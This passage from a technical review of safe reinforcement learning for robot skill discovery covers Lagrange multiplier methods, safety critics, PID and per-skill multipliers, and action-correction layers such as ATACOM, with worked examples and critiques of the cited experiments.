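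Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that such ties are common. Without constraints, there is always an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state, but the optimal policy under a constraint often has to choose at random. The right multiplier must make both kinds of policy equally good, so it doesn't determine which one the program picks. In their example, an agent moves between a central room and two side rooms. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and otherwise be in the centre as much as possible. If the multipliers for both side rooms are below 1, the agent returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there. If the multiplier for one side room is above 1 and is the higher of the two, the agent stays in that room permanently. If both multipliers are exactly 1, every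 policy earns the same, correct or not.

Alternating the two updates meets the limit on average over the rounds, but the policy in any single round may be far from meeting it. In the bold and cautious example, a designer who stopped training at an arbitrary point would have a five-in-six chance of getting a wholly cautious robot and a one-in-six chance of getting one that fails 20% of the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving λ to the policy as an extra input and continuing to update it after training. They prove that the long-run average then satisfies the constraint with probability 1. Safe episodes lower λ, which lets the policy take more risk in later ones. This suits a limit on battery use or on time spent in a room, but not a hazard such as a drop, where five safe episodes would allow the robot a one-in-five chance of falling in the sixth.

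### Estimating failure before it happens

To apply a price to violations, the program has to know which actions cause them. The indicator I(s) can't show this, because it gives no warning before the failure. Srinivasan and colleagues use a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

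Q_safe(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·γ_safe·E[Q_safe(s',a')],

where s' is the next state, a' is the action the policy takes there, and γ_safe is a discount factor for safety, separate from the one for reward. In an unsafe state the value is 1. Elsewhere it is the average value at the next step, reduced by the discount. With γ_safe = 0.9, a robot that is certain to fall in three steps has a value of 0.9³, or 0.73. If it has only a 30% chance of falling in three steps and no chance of falling later, the value is 0.22.

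To train the critic, the program takes a recorded transition, computes the right-hand side with a slowly changing copy of the network, and shifts the critic's estimate towards the result. Over many updates, high values spread backwards from the failures to the states and actions that led to them.

The factor 1 − I(s) stops the count at the first failure. *Recovery RL* (2020) explains that this differs from the usual Bellman equation because it assumes that the episode ends there. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of methods for autonomous driving, lets episodes continue but keeps the factor because the factor caps the critic's value at 1, which prevents overestimation. When episodes continue, however, the factor also gives every action in an unsafe state a value of exactly 1, so training with an accurate critic does not push the policy toward actions that lead out of the hazard.

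Srinivasan and colleagues trained their critic in a setting where failures were harmless, then used it while the agent learned a harder task. The agent discarded any proposed action whose critic value exceeded ε, and a Lagrange multiplier penalised the policy for proposing such actions. A simulated quadruped that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second then had to run at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of cases during learning, about a third as often as without the critic. In another simulation, with random disturbances, the direct route to the goal passed between two lava pits. The agent went around the pits when ε was 0.05 but between them when ε was 0.2. On a third task, rotating a cube in a robotic hand, the agent trained with this method dropped the cube least often, but an unconstrained agent rotated it better.

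Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε. The proof assumes a perfectly accurate critic, earlier training data that cover every state and action met later, and a safe next step from every state that isn't already unsafe. This last assumption rules out irrecoverable states, such as when the robot is too close to the edge to brake. They state that they make these assumptions only for the analysis, not in the experiments.

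### Safety-Aware Skill Discovery

In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that wrote *Do's and Don'ts*, combined the safety critic with skill discovery. The same five researchers had presented an earlier version, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, at a 2022 workshop on trustworthy robotics. In the workshop abstract they promised good performance on later tasks "with safety guarantees", but in the 2023 abstract they mention only satisfying safety constraints. The change is apt because the proof by Srinivasan and colleagues depends on discarding dangerous actions, while the 2023 algorithm, SASD, discards none and relies on the multiplier alone to make the skills safe.

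The formal problem is to maximise the mutual information between skill codes and state transitions, subject to the requirement that the probability of being in an unsafe state, averaged over the states the policy visits, be below ε. Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The program draws a skill code z, keeps it for n time steps, draws another, and continues until the episode ends.
2. The simulated robots carry out these sequences with the current policy, and the program records each transition together with its code and the value of I(s).
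3. The discriminator trains on the new transitions to recognise the code from the movement.
4. The program uses the updated discriminator to compute the discovery reward for each transition.
5. The safety critic takes a training step on its Bellman equation.
6. The policy trains to increase Q_skill(s,a,z) − λ(Q_safe(s,a) − ε), where Q_skill estimates the discovery reward still to come.
7. The multiplier λ rises if the average of Q_safe is above ε and falls if it is below, but never goes under zero.

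SASD uses LSD's discovery reward, (φ(s') − φ(s))·z. It carries out the sixth step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. To see how the multiplier affects that step, suppose one action has a Q_skill of 3.0 and a 0.25 discounted probability of failure, and another has 2.5 and 0.05. The policy shifts towards the riskier action when λ is below 2.5 and towards the safer one when λ is above 2.5.

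SASD's first step addresses the problem that a later controller starts each skill wherever the last one ended. Each training episode includes several randomly chosen skills, so the policy trains on switches between skills, and the critic learns which switches end in failure. However, a controller repeats whatever sequences serve its task, including some that random sampling seldom produces.

SASD also restricts skill codes to vectors of length 1, sampled uniformly from the surface of a sphere. If the codes could have any length, a controller might pick one far longer than any used in training, and the robot's behaviour would be unpredictable.

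The networks do not all receive the same information:

| Network | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Discriminator, including the encoder φ | The object's position and orientation |
| Skill policy | The object's position, orientation and velocity; the robot's joint states; the skill code |
| Safety critic | The object's position, orientation and velocity; the robot's joint states; the action |
| Controller for later tasks | The object's position, orientation and velocity; the robot's joint states; the goal |

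The discriminator receives only the object's pose, so the robot is rewarded for moving the object in many ways, and arm movements earn nothing unless the object moves. This keeps discovery focused on manipulation, but the latent space of states does not include joint speeds or contact forces. The critic receives more inputs, but not contact force, which is one of the quantities that SASD limits, so it has to infer the force from positions and movements. In the paper's formulas, the critic doesn't receive the skill code either. The code determines what the robot does next, so the same state and action can be safe under one code and dangerous under another, and a critic without the code can only estimate an average over both.

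### The limit stated and the limit trained

SASD's stated constraint limits the share of visited states that are unsafe, but its training objective uses the average value of the safety critic, which also counts future failures. This substitution errs on the side of safety if the critic is accurate. Q_safe equals 1 in an unsafe state and is at least zero elsewhere, so it is never smaller than I(s). If its average is at most ε, the share of unsafe states is therefore also at most ε.

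How much it adds depends on the discount factor, γ_safe. A failure that is certain to happen k steps ahead has a value of γ_safe to the power k. Kim and colleagues do not state the factor they used, so the table shows three possibilities. Srinivasan and colleagues used 0.7 by default. The last column gives the average critic value for a robot whose only violation in each 300-step episode happens at step 250.

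| γ_safe | Certain failure in 10 steps | In 50 steps | In 100 steps | Average with one violation in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.00000002 | practically 0 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 3.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 31% |

With a discount factor of 0.7, a failure 50 steps away adds almost nothing to the critic's estimate. The critic therefore discourages only the last few actions before a failure, when it may already be too late to recover. The filter used by Srinivasan and colleagues has the same weakness. At their default settings, it allows an action that makes failure certain in seven steps, because 0.7⁷ is about 0.08, which is below the threshold ε of 0.1. A robot that needs 50 steps to brake would need a much higher discount factor.

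The last column also shows how much both limits differ from a limit per episode. If ε is 5% and the factor is 0.7 or 0.9, a robot that breaks a rule once in every episode still meets the limit. With a factor of 0.99, the same robot exceeds the limit six times over. Two designers who both choose ε = 5% could therefore end up with very different robots if they use different factors.

### The experiment with a two-armed robot

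Kim and colleagues tested SASD on a simulation of AMBIDEX, a robot with two arms and 14 joints that stands at a table with a box on it. They ran 16,000 copies of the simulation in parallel, each at 100 updates per second. A training episode lasted 300 steps and consisted of three skills of 100 steps each. Discovery took up to 12 hours on a single graphics processor. The aim was for the robot to learn to push, grasp, flip and rotate the box with both hands. A state was unsafe if any of these held:

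- a joint was beyond 95% of its physical range;
- a joint was turning at more than 10 radians per second;
- the robot was subject to a contact force of 100 newtons or more;
- a hand was moving at more than 2 metres per second;
- the box was outside the area that the robot could reach.

The paper reports a safety rate, the proportion of episodes without a violation of any kind. This measure is stricter than the limit SASD trains on, so the results are better evidence of safety than a low average cost would have been.

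The robot trained with the constraint handled the box within reach and without excessive force, whereas without the constraint it kept pushing the box out of reach and applied forces above the threshold. Lowering ε raised the safety rate, as expected. The rate also settled early in training, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the very large number of simulated samples and the variety of experience that skill discovery produces.

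The final discovery reward showed no significant correlation with the safety rate, so greater safety did not visibly reduce the variety of skills. In the bold and cautious example, by contrast, a tighter limit always lowers the reward. The difference may arise because the discovery reward depends only on the box. Slamming a joint into its end stop earns no reward by itself, so the robot loses little reward by avoiding it. Kim and colleagues don't expect the result to hold for other discovery rewards, constraints or robots, and they leave a more comprehensive evaluation to future work.

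They then had the robot switch skills more or less often than in training, and the safety rate hardly changed. When episodes ran longer than 300 steps, the rate gradually declined but stayed above 90%. Some decline is unavoidable, because a longer episode gives the robot more chances to break a rule. Still, a safety rate of just over 90% means that nearly one episode in ten contains a violation. That may be tolerable if the violation is a hand briefly moving too fast, but not if it is a force that could injure someone, and the overall rate doesn't show which kind occurred.

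Three later tasks tested whether the skills were useful. The robot had to turn the box to a target orientation, move it to a target position, or do both at once. For each task, a controller learned to choose skill codes, with the negative distance to the target as its reward and no safety term. Kim and colleagues compared three approaches:

| Approach | How the robot learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
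| SASD | A controller chose among skills learned under the constraint | Best task performance and highest safety, and the fastest learning |
| Skill discovery without safety | A controller chose among unconstrained skills | Faster learning than from scratch, but a safety rate near zero on every task |
| Safe reinforcement learning from scratch | The robot learned the task and a safety critic together, with no prior skills | Slowest learning and the greatest variation |

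With unconstrained skills, the controller could choose any code, but almost none of its episodes stayed within all five limits. This confirms that a hazard learned during discovery carries over into later tasks.

More surprisingly, the constrained skills also led to faster learning. Kim and colleagues suggest that the constraint leaves the controller fewer possibilities to search. A more specific explanation is that a box shoved out of reach can't be turned or moved to a target, so skills that keep it within reach are better for all three tasks, whether or not they are safer. The researchers acknowledge that the limit keeping the box within reach uses knowledge of the tasks and would interfere with others, such as throwing. They applied all five limits together, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from this one.

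The comparison with learning from scratch is also uneven because that robot had no earlier training, and Kim and colleagues call a direct comparison of the variation unfair. They did not compare SASD with other safe reinforcement learning algorithms or with skill discovery that uses a well-chosen fixed penalty. The experiment shows that skills trained with a multiplier can be much safer than skills trained with no constraint, but not whether a multiplier works better than simpler remedies.

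### From simulation to a physical robot

These results all come from simulation, and Kim and colleagues leave transfer to a real robot for future work. On the project's web page, they go further and say that a person could safely operate the robot remotely just by selecting skills, because the skills "inherently" satisfy the constraints. The measured rates don't support the word "inherently". Simulated contact forces are also approximate, so a skill that peaks at 95 newtons in simulation might well exceed 100 on a real table.

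Cathomen and colleagues have since transferred skills from simulation to a real quadruped, using fixed penalties for rough behaviour. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* describes URSA, which instead kept a constraint and a multiplier and learned directly on a Unitree A1 quadruped from five hours of real movement. URSA rewards forward speed and stability as well as variety, so it is not fully unsupervised. The designer defines a safe state as one in which the robot is upright.

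URSA's multiplier differs from SASD's in two respects. A network computes it from the state and the skill code, so a dangerous skill can have a high price while a harmless one has a low price. Such networks can oscillate severely under the ordinary update rule, as Zhang and colleagues report. URSA also keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1 for stability and uses it to divide the policy's attention. Leaving out a second multiplier that makes the robot follow the requested skill, the objective is

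(1 − λ)·V(s,z) − λ·C(s,z),

where V is the expected reward and C the expected cost. At λ = 0.5, a unit of cost counts as much as a unit of reward. At 0.9 it counts nine times as much, and at 1 the policy trains on safety alone. The ceiling on λ therefore doesn't put a ceiling on the price of a violation relative to reward.

The program also draws new skill codes from a store of 4,096 examples of behaviour, and it never adds an example from an unsafe state. This makes the robot less likely to practise falling. SASD instead draws its codes uniformly and relies on the multiplier to make each one safe.

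The resulting skills included low, crouching gaits and more agile walks. When the researchers disabled joints or whole legs, the robot tried its learned skills until one still worked. It outperformed a robot trained on a single way of walking in three of five real damage tests. These tests measure variety and recovery, but not how often the robot fell while learning. A person had to carry the robot back whenever it left the training area.

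In both SASD and URSA, the designer has to list the hazards before training. Hussonnois et al. (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, consider this a weakness of safety-aware skill discovery because it depends on the user's prior knowledge of the domain. They prefer to have a person judge skills during training, once the agent has learned some.

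## Why the multiplier can leave some skills unsafe

Even if the designer lists every hazard, a robot trained with a multiplier can learn dangerous skills. The training program sets the multiplier, λ, from past measurements averaged across skills. As a result, λ can be wrong for the current policy, and a value that suits the skills overall can be far too low for one of them. Some of these failures are obvious in training logs, but others occur while the usual curves look normal.

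### When the price arrives late

The ordinary update adds each round's excess violation to λ, so λ is a running total of past excesses. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that engineers call this integral control. λ keeps rising as long as violations exceed the limit, even if they are shrinking, so it peaks when violations have come back down to the limit, not when they are at their worst. The robot then becomes overcautious, λ slowly falls, and the violations return.

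In the logs, the violation rate and λ both oscillate, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. Safety Gym is a set of simulations in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards.

A simple case shows where the swings come from. Let x measure how boldly the robot moves. Each unit of boldness earns one unit of reward, and the limit is x ≤ 1. At price λ, the policy's boldness changes at the rate 1 − λ, while λ changes at the rate α(x − 1), where α is its learning rate. Together these give

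x″ = −α(x − 1),

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. Boldness swings around 1 forever. In most real problems, the curvature of the reward and the cost supplies some friction, so the swings die down, but this can take a long time.

The remedy adds two terms to λ. A proportional term responds to the current excess, and a derivative term responds to any increase since the previous round. In the spring example, a proportional term of strength β adds −βx′ to the right-hand side, which is friction. The full rule, called PID control after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, is

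λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ is the current excess and I is the running total of excesses, which can't go below zero. The last quantity, ∂, is the increase in violation since the previous round, or zero if violation fell. Each of the three constants K sets the strength of one term.

Suppose the limit is 5 unsafe steps per episode and the robot has so far been exactly at the limit, with a running total of zero. The table uses K_I = 0.1 and sets the other two constants to 0.5. It gives both rules the same violations so that their responses can be compared, although in practice the rules would lead to different behaviour.

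| Round | Unsafe steps per episode | Running total of excess | λ with the integral term only | λ with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Violations peak in round 2, and so does λ under PID control. Under integral control alone, λ doesn't peak until round 4, and it is still near its maximum in round 5 although the robot is well within the limit. PID control still needs the integral term. Without it, λ would drop to zero whenever the robot settled exactly at the limit, and no penalty would keep the robot there.

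On a button-pressing task with a simulated quadruped, a proportional term removed the swings at four limits and kept the reward high. Raising the learning rate of λ also shrank the swings, but at high rates λ jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term slowed the rise in violations toward the limit and kept them from overshooting it.

The right value of the multiplier λ also depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward becomes ten times larger, λ must also become ten times larger to have the same effect. This could be a particular problem in skill discovery, because the network that computes the reward keeps changing during training. Stooke and colleagues correct for scale by rescaling the policy's cost gradient to the length of its reward gradient, so that reward and cost have equal influence when λ = 1. With this correction, training went almost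 identically when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1 or by 10. They tested it on ordinary task rewards, not on skill discovery.

### How much better update rules help

Later studies have not consistently found that PID control improves on the ordinary update. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different way of enforcing safety, found no significant difference between the two, even after extensive tuning. In their 2026 paper on augmented Lagrangian multipliers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 empirical study by Spoor and colleagues as finding that PID control often does no better than the ordinary update.

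*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It compares both rules with one based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering. The ADRC rule starts with a target equal to the current level of violation and lowers it smoothly to the limit. It also estimates how much of the recent change in violations comes from noise, policy updates and other disturbances, and adjusts λ to cancel their effect. The table shows violation rates during training on a task in which a simulated racing car drives to a goal.

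| Learning algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The researchers were testing their own method, ADRC, and its advantage over PID ranges from 2 to 25 percentage points. ADRC's performance also depends on its settings. With PPO, raising one of its constants from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%. On a swimming task, the finished policies did better with ADRC than with PID, but violation rates were still 12% and 14%. A better update rule can reduce violations considerably, but none of these rules comes close to enforcing a hard constraint.

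### When a safe average hides a dangerous skill

A steadier λ can also lower the average safety cost without making the worst episodes any safer. *Saute RL* reports this for a simulated car driving to a goal. Replacing the ordinary update with PID control reduced the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the 99th percentile, the cost that only one episode in a hundred exceeded, from about 64 to 83.

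In skill discovery, the failures may all come from one skill. If one of 50 equally likely skills fails in every episode and the others never fail, the average failure rate is 2%. This is below a limit of 5%, so the multiplier λ falls to zero and stays there. The dangerous skill then trains on the discovery reward alone, as it would without a constraint.

The logs of such a run look good, with violations below the limit and λ at zero. To find the problem, the designer has to record a violation rate for each skill code or, if codes are continuous, for each group of similar codes.

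The remedy is to give each skill its own multiplier:

λ_z ← max(0, λ_z + η(C_z − ε)),

where C_z is the failure rate under code z. In the example, the dangerous skill exceeds its limit by 95 percentage points, so its price rises every round until its behaviour changes. The prices of the other 49 skills stay at zero. The drawback is that each estimate now relies on a fiftieth of the data, so the individual prices are noisier than a shared one.

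When the skill code is continuous, it isn't possible to store a separate multiplier for every skill, so a network has to compute the multiplier from the code. The network can also take the state as an input, so the multiplier can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that with a single multiplier for all states, a policy can be overcautious in safe states and still be unsafe in dangerous ones.

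### Why multiplier networks oscillate

A network that computes λ has the same delay as a single multiplier, and two further problems. First, when training raises λ at a dangerous state, the network also raises it at similar states nearby, including safe ones, so the robot may stop visiting the whole area. Second, as training moves on to other states, the network can lose the high λ it had learned for the hazard, even though the hazard is still there. The robot then returns, and the cycle starts again. In the logs, the violation rate and the reward both fluctuate, and a map of λ over the state space keeps changing.

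Zhang, Yang and colleagues address this with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. Let F(s) be the discounted number of future violations from state s, and let ρ be the strength of the added penalty. The price that the policy then faces at state s is

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

If λ(s) is 2, ρ is 5 and F(s) is 0.3, the penalty weight on the policy is 3.5 even before the network changes. The ρF(s) term acts much like the proportional term in PID control.

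The method also trains the network differently. The usual update adjusts the network's weights in proportion to the violation, but the same adjustment can change λ a lot at one state and hardly at all at another. The new method computes the desired value of λ, 3.5 in the example, and trains the network to output it. Oscillations increased when the researchers went back to the usual update but kept the squared penalty.

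Across eight simulated tasks, including driving, running and swimming, with five runs of each, the method gave the best overall balance of reward and safety among those compared. A single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly, while PID control was steadier but often earned less reward. With the new method, the area around each obstacle where the multiplier was high grew as the robot's speed increased, reflecting the longer braking distance. The ordinary network's multiplier was high across almost the whole area at high speed.

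The proof that the multipliers converge assumes that the reward is a concave function of the policy and the violations are a convex one. Neural-network policies don't generally satisfy this assumption. The experiments relaxed the limit on F(s) from zero to 0.1 to keep the robots from becoming too cautious. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the relaxed limit would allow a single unsafe step that is certain to occur 230 steps later. Each policy also learned only one task, with no skill code. In skill discovery, both F and λ would need the code as an input.

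### URSA's limit for every skill

URSA, the method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, learned on a physical quadruped, and its multiplier network does receive the skill code. URSA limits expected discounted cost to C(s,z) ≤ 0 for every skill. How strict that limit is depends on the cost function, and the paper uses two cost functions.

In the experiments where the robot learned its own skill codes, the cost was 0.7 minus a score for how upright the robot was, so it was negative when the robot stood well. Suppose the score is 1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it has fallen. Each upright step then has a cost of −0.3, and each fallen step has a cost of 0.7. With URSA's discount factor of 0.995, the robot can fall, lie on the ground for 71 steps (about 3.5 seconds at 20 steps a second), get up and stay upright, and its expected cost from the moment of the fall is still below zero.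 The constraint therefore discourages the robot from staying down but still allows it to fall.

For another experiment, in which the robot learned to walk and turn at different speeds, the paper uses a stricter cost. It adds up how far each of four posture scores falls below 0.7. Scores above 0.7 add nothing, so the cost is never negative, and good posture at one moment can't make up for a fall at another.

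URSA trains its policy mostly on predictions from a learned model of the robot, which cover the next 15 steps, or three quarters of a second. Later events affect training only through the critics' estimates. The real robot runs the current policy to collect data, and nothing overrides an action that is about to make it fall.

As URSA's multiplier rises, the policy also puts less weight on following the selected skill code. If a controller selects a dangerous skill, a well-trained policy should therefore do something safer, although the resulting movement may differ from the one selected.

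URSA draws new codes from examples recorded in safe states. Each example describes a single moment, but a skill is an average over time, and a robot can pass safely through a posture or speed that it can't maintain. In the speed experiment, the robot followed commands less accurately at target speeds further from zero, and the paper suggests that it could reach some of these speeds but not sustain them. An example from a safe moment is therefore weak evidence that the corresponding skill is safe.

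The repertoire covered four times as wide a range of joint angles as the repertoires of two comparison methods, and it helped the robot cope with damage in five of nine simulated tests. The paper gives no count of falls or other violations, in simulation or on the real robot, so these results can't show how well the constraint worked. The researchers suggest that future work learn the boundary of the safe region from data, since URSA relies on a hand-written one.

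### Fixed penalties as an alternative

Cathomen and colleagues don't use a multiplier, so they avoid the problems of a changing one. Their penalties for joint strain have fixed weights and apply to every skill. Their style reward subtracts 30 points for each thigh, shank or torso contact. The program draws this reward's weight at random during training and gives it to the policy as an input, so an operator can later raise it to make the robot more cautious. The paper also calls this weight λ, but it isn't a Lagrange multiplier, because it doesn't change in response to violations.

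The style reward worked well in simulation. The table shows the percentage of steps with an unwanted contact, averaged over five runs.

| Body part | Without the style reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Torso | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Shank | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| Thigh | 4.04% | 0.03% |

The skills also became easier to tell apart, so here safety did not come at the expense of distinct skills. Another advantage of a fixed penalty over a shared multiplier is that it would penalise the dangerous skill in the repertoire of 50 at every violation, however safe the other 49 were.

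The multiplier can't guarantee any particular level of safety. In a later navigation test, the researchers compared skills learned with different discovery rewards but the same style reward and penalties. With METRA alone, the robot's torso hit something in 38% of episodes, although this figure varied widely between runs. With their combination of METRA and DIAYN, this happened in about 1% of episodes. With DIAYN alone, it never happened, but the robot usually ran out of time before reaching its goal. Whether the penalties are strong enough can therefore depend on the discovery reward.

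The penalties also covered only the robot's own body and movement. When the researchers rewarded the robot for moving a 10-kilogram box, it often learned to push the box by ramming it. It also didn't learn to avoid obstacles in a space full of them. The researchers acknowledge that their method still lacks hard safety guarantees.

### What the duality theorem does not promise

The theorem by Paternain and colleagues compares two optimal values, so it doesn't show that the multiplier makes the final policy from training safe. That policy may be the riskier half of a mixture that meets the limit only on average, in which case it exceeds the limit on its own.

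A hard constraint also fails the theorem's condition that some policy stay strictly below the limit, because no policy can do so when the tolerance is zero and costs are never negative. The excess over the limit is then never negative either, so the multiplier rises after every violation and otherwise stays the same.

Skill discovery adds a further difficulty because the theorem assumes a fixed reward, whereas the discovery reward changes whenever the encoder or discriminator does. A multiplier that was large enough earlier in training may be too small once changes in the encoder reward fast movement in a new way. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs that the training process converges require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. The robot may therefore commit many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

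### Limits that no policy can meet

Sometimes λ climbs steadily while the violation rate stays flat. This can mean that the limit is impossible to meet, or only that the policy hasn't yet found a safe way to behave. A designer can check by training a separate policy only to minimise violations. If that policy also exceeds the limit after long training, the limit is probably too strict for the robot, and the designer should change the limit, the robot's starting states or the robot itself.

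An impossible limit also makes the skills less diverse. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep a large λ from destabilising training. At λ = 99, the reward has a weight of 1% and the cost 99%. In skill discovery, all the codes would tend towards whatever behaviour causes the fewest violations, such as standing still, and the robot would still exceed the limit.

When the multiplier varies by state, the safety limit can be impossible to meet in some states and easy to meet in others. Updates based on an irrecoverable state, such as one where the robot is too close to an edge to stop, keep raising the multiplier there, and the network may also raise it in nearby states where braking would still work. Leaving irrecoverable states out of the multiplier's training data would avoid this, but the designer would first have to identify them.

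### When the critic is wrong

The policy responds to estimated risk, so an error in the safety critic can make a dangerous action look safer than it is. Training also tends to favour actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both carry a 10% risk of failure and earn the same reward, but the critic estimates 4% for the first and 12% for the second. Training shifts the policy towards the first, which lowers the average estimated risk but leaves the real risk unchanged. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes biased value estimates as a weakness of all off-policy methods (those that learn from stored experience), including ones that use a Lagrange multiplier.

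In SASD, the skill-discovery method tested on the two-armed robot, the same critic also sets λ. If the critic underestimates risk everywhere, λ falls when it should rise. Stooke and colleagues instead update λ from the costs they measure in each episode, so a faulty critic can still distort the policy's training, but λ reflects the violations that occur.

The critic may be underestimating violations if the logs show its average estimate below the limit while the measured violation rate is above it. The opposite pattern is harmless, because the critic's estimate also includes future violations. To make underestimation less likely, Zhang, Yang and colleagues train two critics and use the higher estimate.

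### Correcting each action

Even with a perfect critic, a multiplier that starts at zero rises only after violations have occurred. On a physical robot, even those violations may be too many. An alternative is to check every action before the robot carries it out and change it if it would violate the constraint.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, do this with a safety layer, a short calculation placed between the policy and the robot. It needs a measurable quantity m(s), such as a temperature or a position, that must stay below a limit M. A network g(s) learns how much each part of the action changes that quantity within one step:

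m(s') ≈ m(s) + g(s)·a.

If the predicted value is above M, the layer replaces a with the closest action that keeps it at M. The replacement is

a* = a − λ*g(s), where λ* = max(0, (g(s)·a + m(s) − M) / (g(s)·g(s))).

This λ* is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer recomputes it at every step, so it doesn't lag or oscillate between training rounds.

Suppose a platform ends 1 metre along a track and the designer sets M at 0.9 metres. The robot is at 0.85 metres and takes ten actions a second, so each metre per second of speed towards the edge moves it 0.1 metres per step. The policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second towards the edge and 0.4 sideways. The predicted position is 0.95 metres, so λ* is 5, and the layer cuts the speed towards the edge to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

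Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, with ten runs of each. Agents with the layer never violated a constraint in the evaluation episodes that followed each training episode. Agents without it that were penalized near the boundary still committed many violations at all six margins the researchers tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because they didn't keep crashing on the way.

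The layer needs less knowledge than a full model of the robot, but it still needs data about unsafe behaviour. The researchers collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task beforehand, stopping an episode only at a violation or a time limit. The count of zero violations excludes this stage. More accurate predictions on the collected data didn't always make the layer safer. Repeating one random action throughout an episode gave better predictions but worse protection than choosing a new action at each step.

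The formula also assumes that a safe action exists and that only one constraint matters at a time. A robot in a corner may violate the second assumption, although no problems appeared near corners in the tested tasks. Because the layer checks only one step ahead, the limits sit slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for braking. A fast or heavy robot would need a wider margin.

### Using a known model of the robot

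ATACOM, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold, relies on more knowledge and can handle several constraints at once. The designer supplies equations for the constraints and a model of the robot in the form

ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u,

where ṡ is the rate of change of the state, f(s) is how the state would change without any control, and G(s) describes the effect of the control u. ATACOM also needs to know how each constraint changes as the state changes.

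ATACOM tracks the remaining safety margin, called the slack, for each constraint. It restricts the robot to movements in which any step towards a boundary uses up an equal amount of slack. As the slack approaches zero, ATACOM shrinks the part of the action that points towards the boundary, while movement along the boundary remains free. It also compensates for existing motion, such as drift towards the boundary, and pushes the robot back if it has crossed.

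The original version also shrinks movements away from the boundary, so a robot that gets close to a hazard has trouble leaving. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with ATACOM-DC, which checks whether an action would bring the robot closer to each boundary and ignores the constraints the robot is moving away from.

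They tested it in simulation on two robot arms playing air hockey and on a drone following a target around an obstacle. The robots learned faster than with the original ATACOM, and violations stayed close to zero. The larger arm's faster movements could still cause small violations because the model left out its motor torques and low-level controller. The safety guarantee holds only if the model and the constraints are perfect. ATACOM also has to be able to counteract the robot's drift, which in practice usually means that the robot can't be at more constraint boundaries at once than it has independent controls.

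An extension called D-ATACOM learns the constraints from data instead, but the robot then violates them more often early in training, before it has learned them. Correction therefore works best for limits that a designer can write down and a robot can predict, such as joint angles or the edges of a workspace. It is much harder to apply to spilling or rough handling.

### When correction makes two skills identical

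A correction can also remove the difference between skills. In the platform example, suppose a second skill code outputs an action of 2 metres per second towards the edge, again with 0.4 sideways. The safety layer calculates λ* = 15 and reduces the speed towards the edge to 0.5, as it did for the first skill, so both codes produce the same movement. In general, the layer gives the same result for any two excessive actions that differ only in how hard they push towards the boundary.

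ATACOM-DC should preserve more variety than the original ATACOM because it doesn't change skills moving away from the boundary. But it can still slow down two skills heading for the boundary until they are hard to tell apart.

How much this matters depends on the discovery reward. Under DIAYN, if two codes produce the same states, the discriminator can only guess between them, and each code earns about 0.69 less per step than it would with perfect recognition. This encourages the policy to make them differ in some other way, such as their sideways movement. METRA gives almost no reward to a skill that pushes against a boundary without moving. But rewards for distance also drive many skills towards the edges of the safe region, where corrections are most frequent.

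A policy trained through the safety layer may also never learn to stop requesting movement towards the edge. When the layer corrects an action, requesting more speed in that direction doesn't change the robot's movement, so that step doesn't directly train the policy to request less. In one of the spaceship tasks, the agent did gradually learn to avoid the walls and needed fewer corrections. If a policy doesn't learn this, its skills are safe only while the layer is running. A designer can detect this dependence by logging both the requested and the executed actions and checking whether corrections are frequent. The logs can also show different requests leading to the same movement, which means that the robot has fewer distinct skills than codes.

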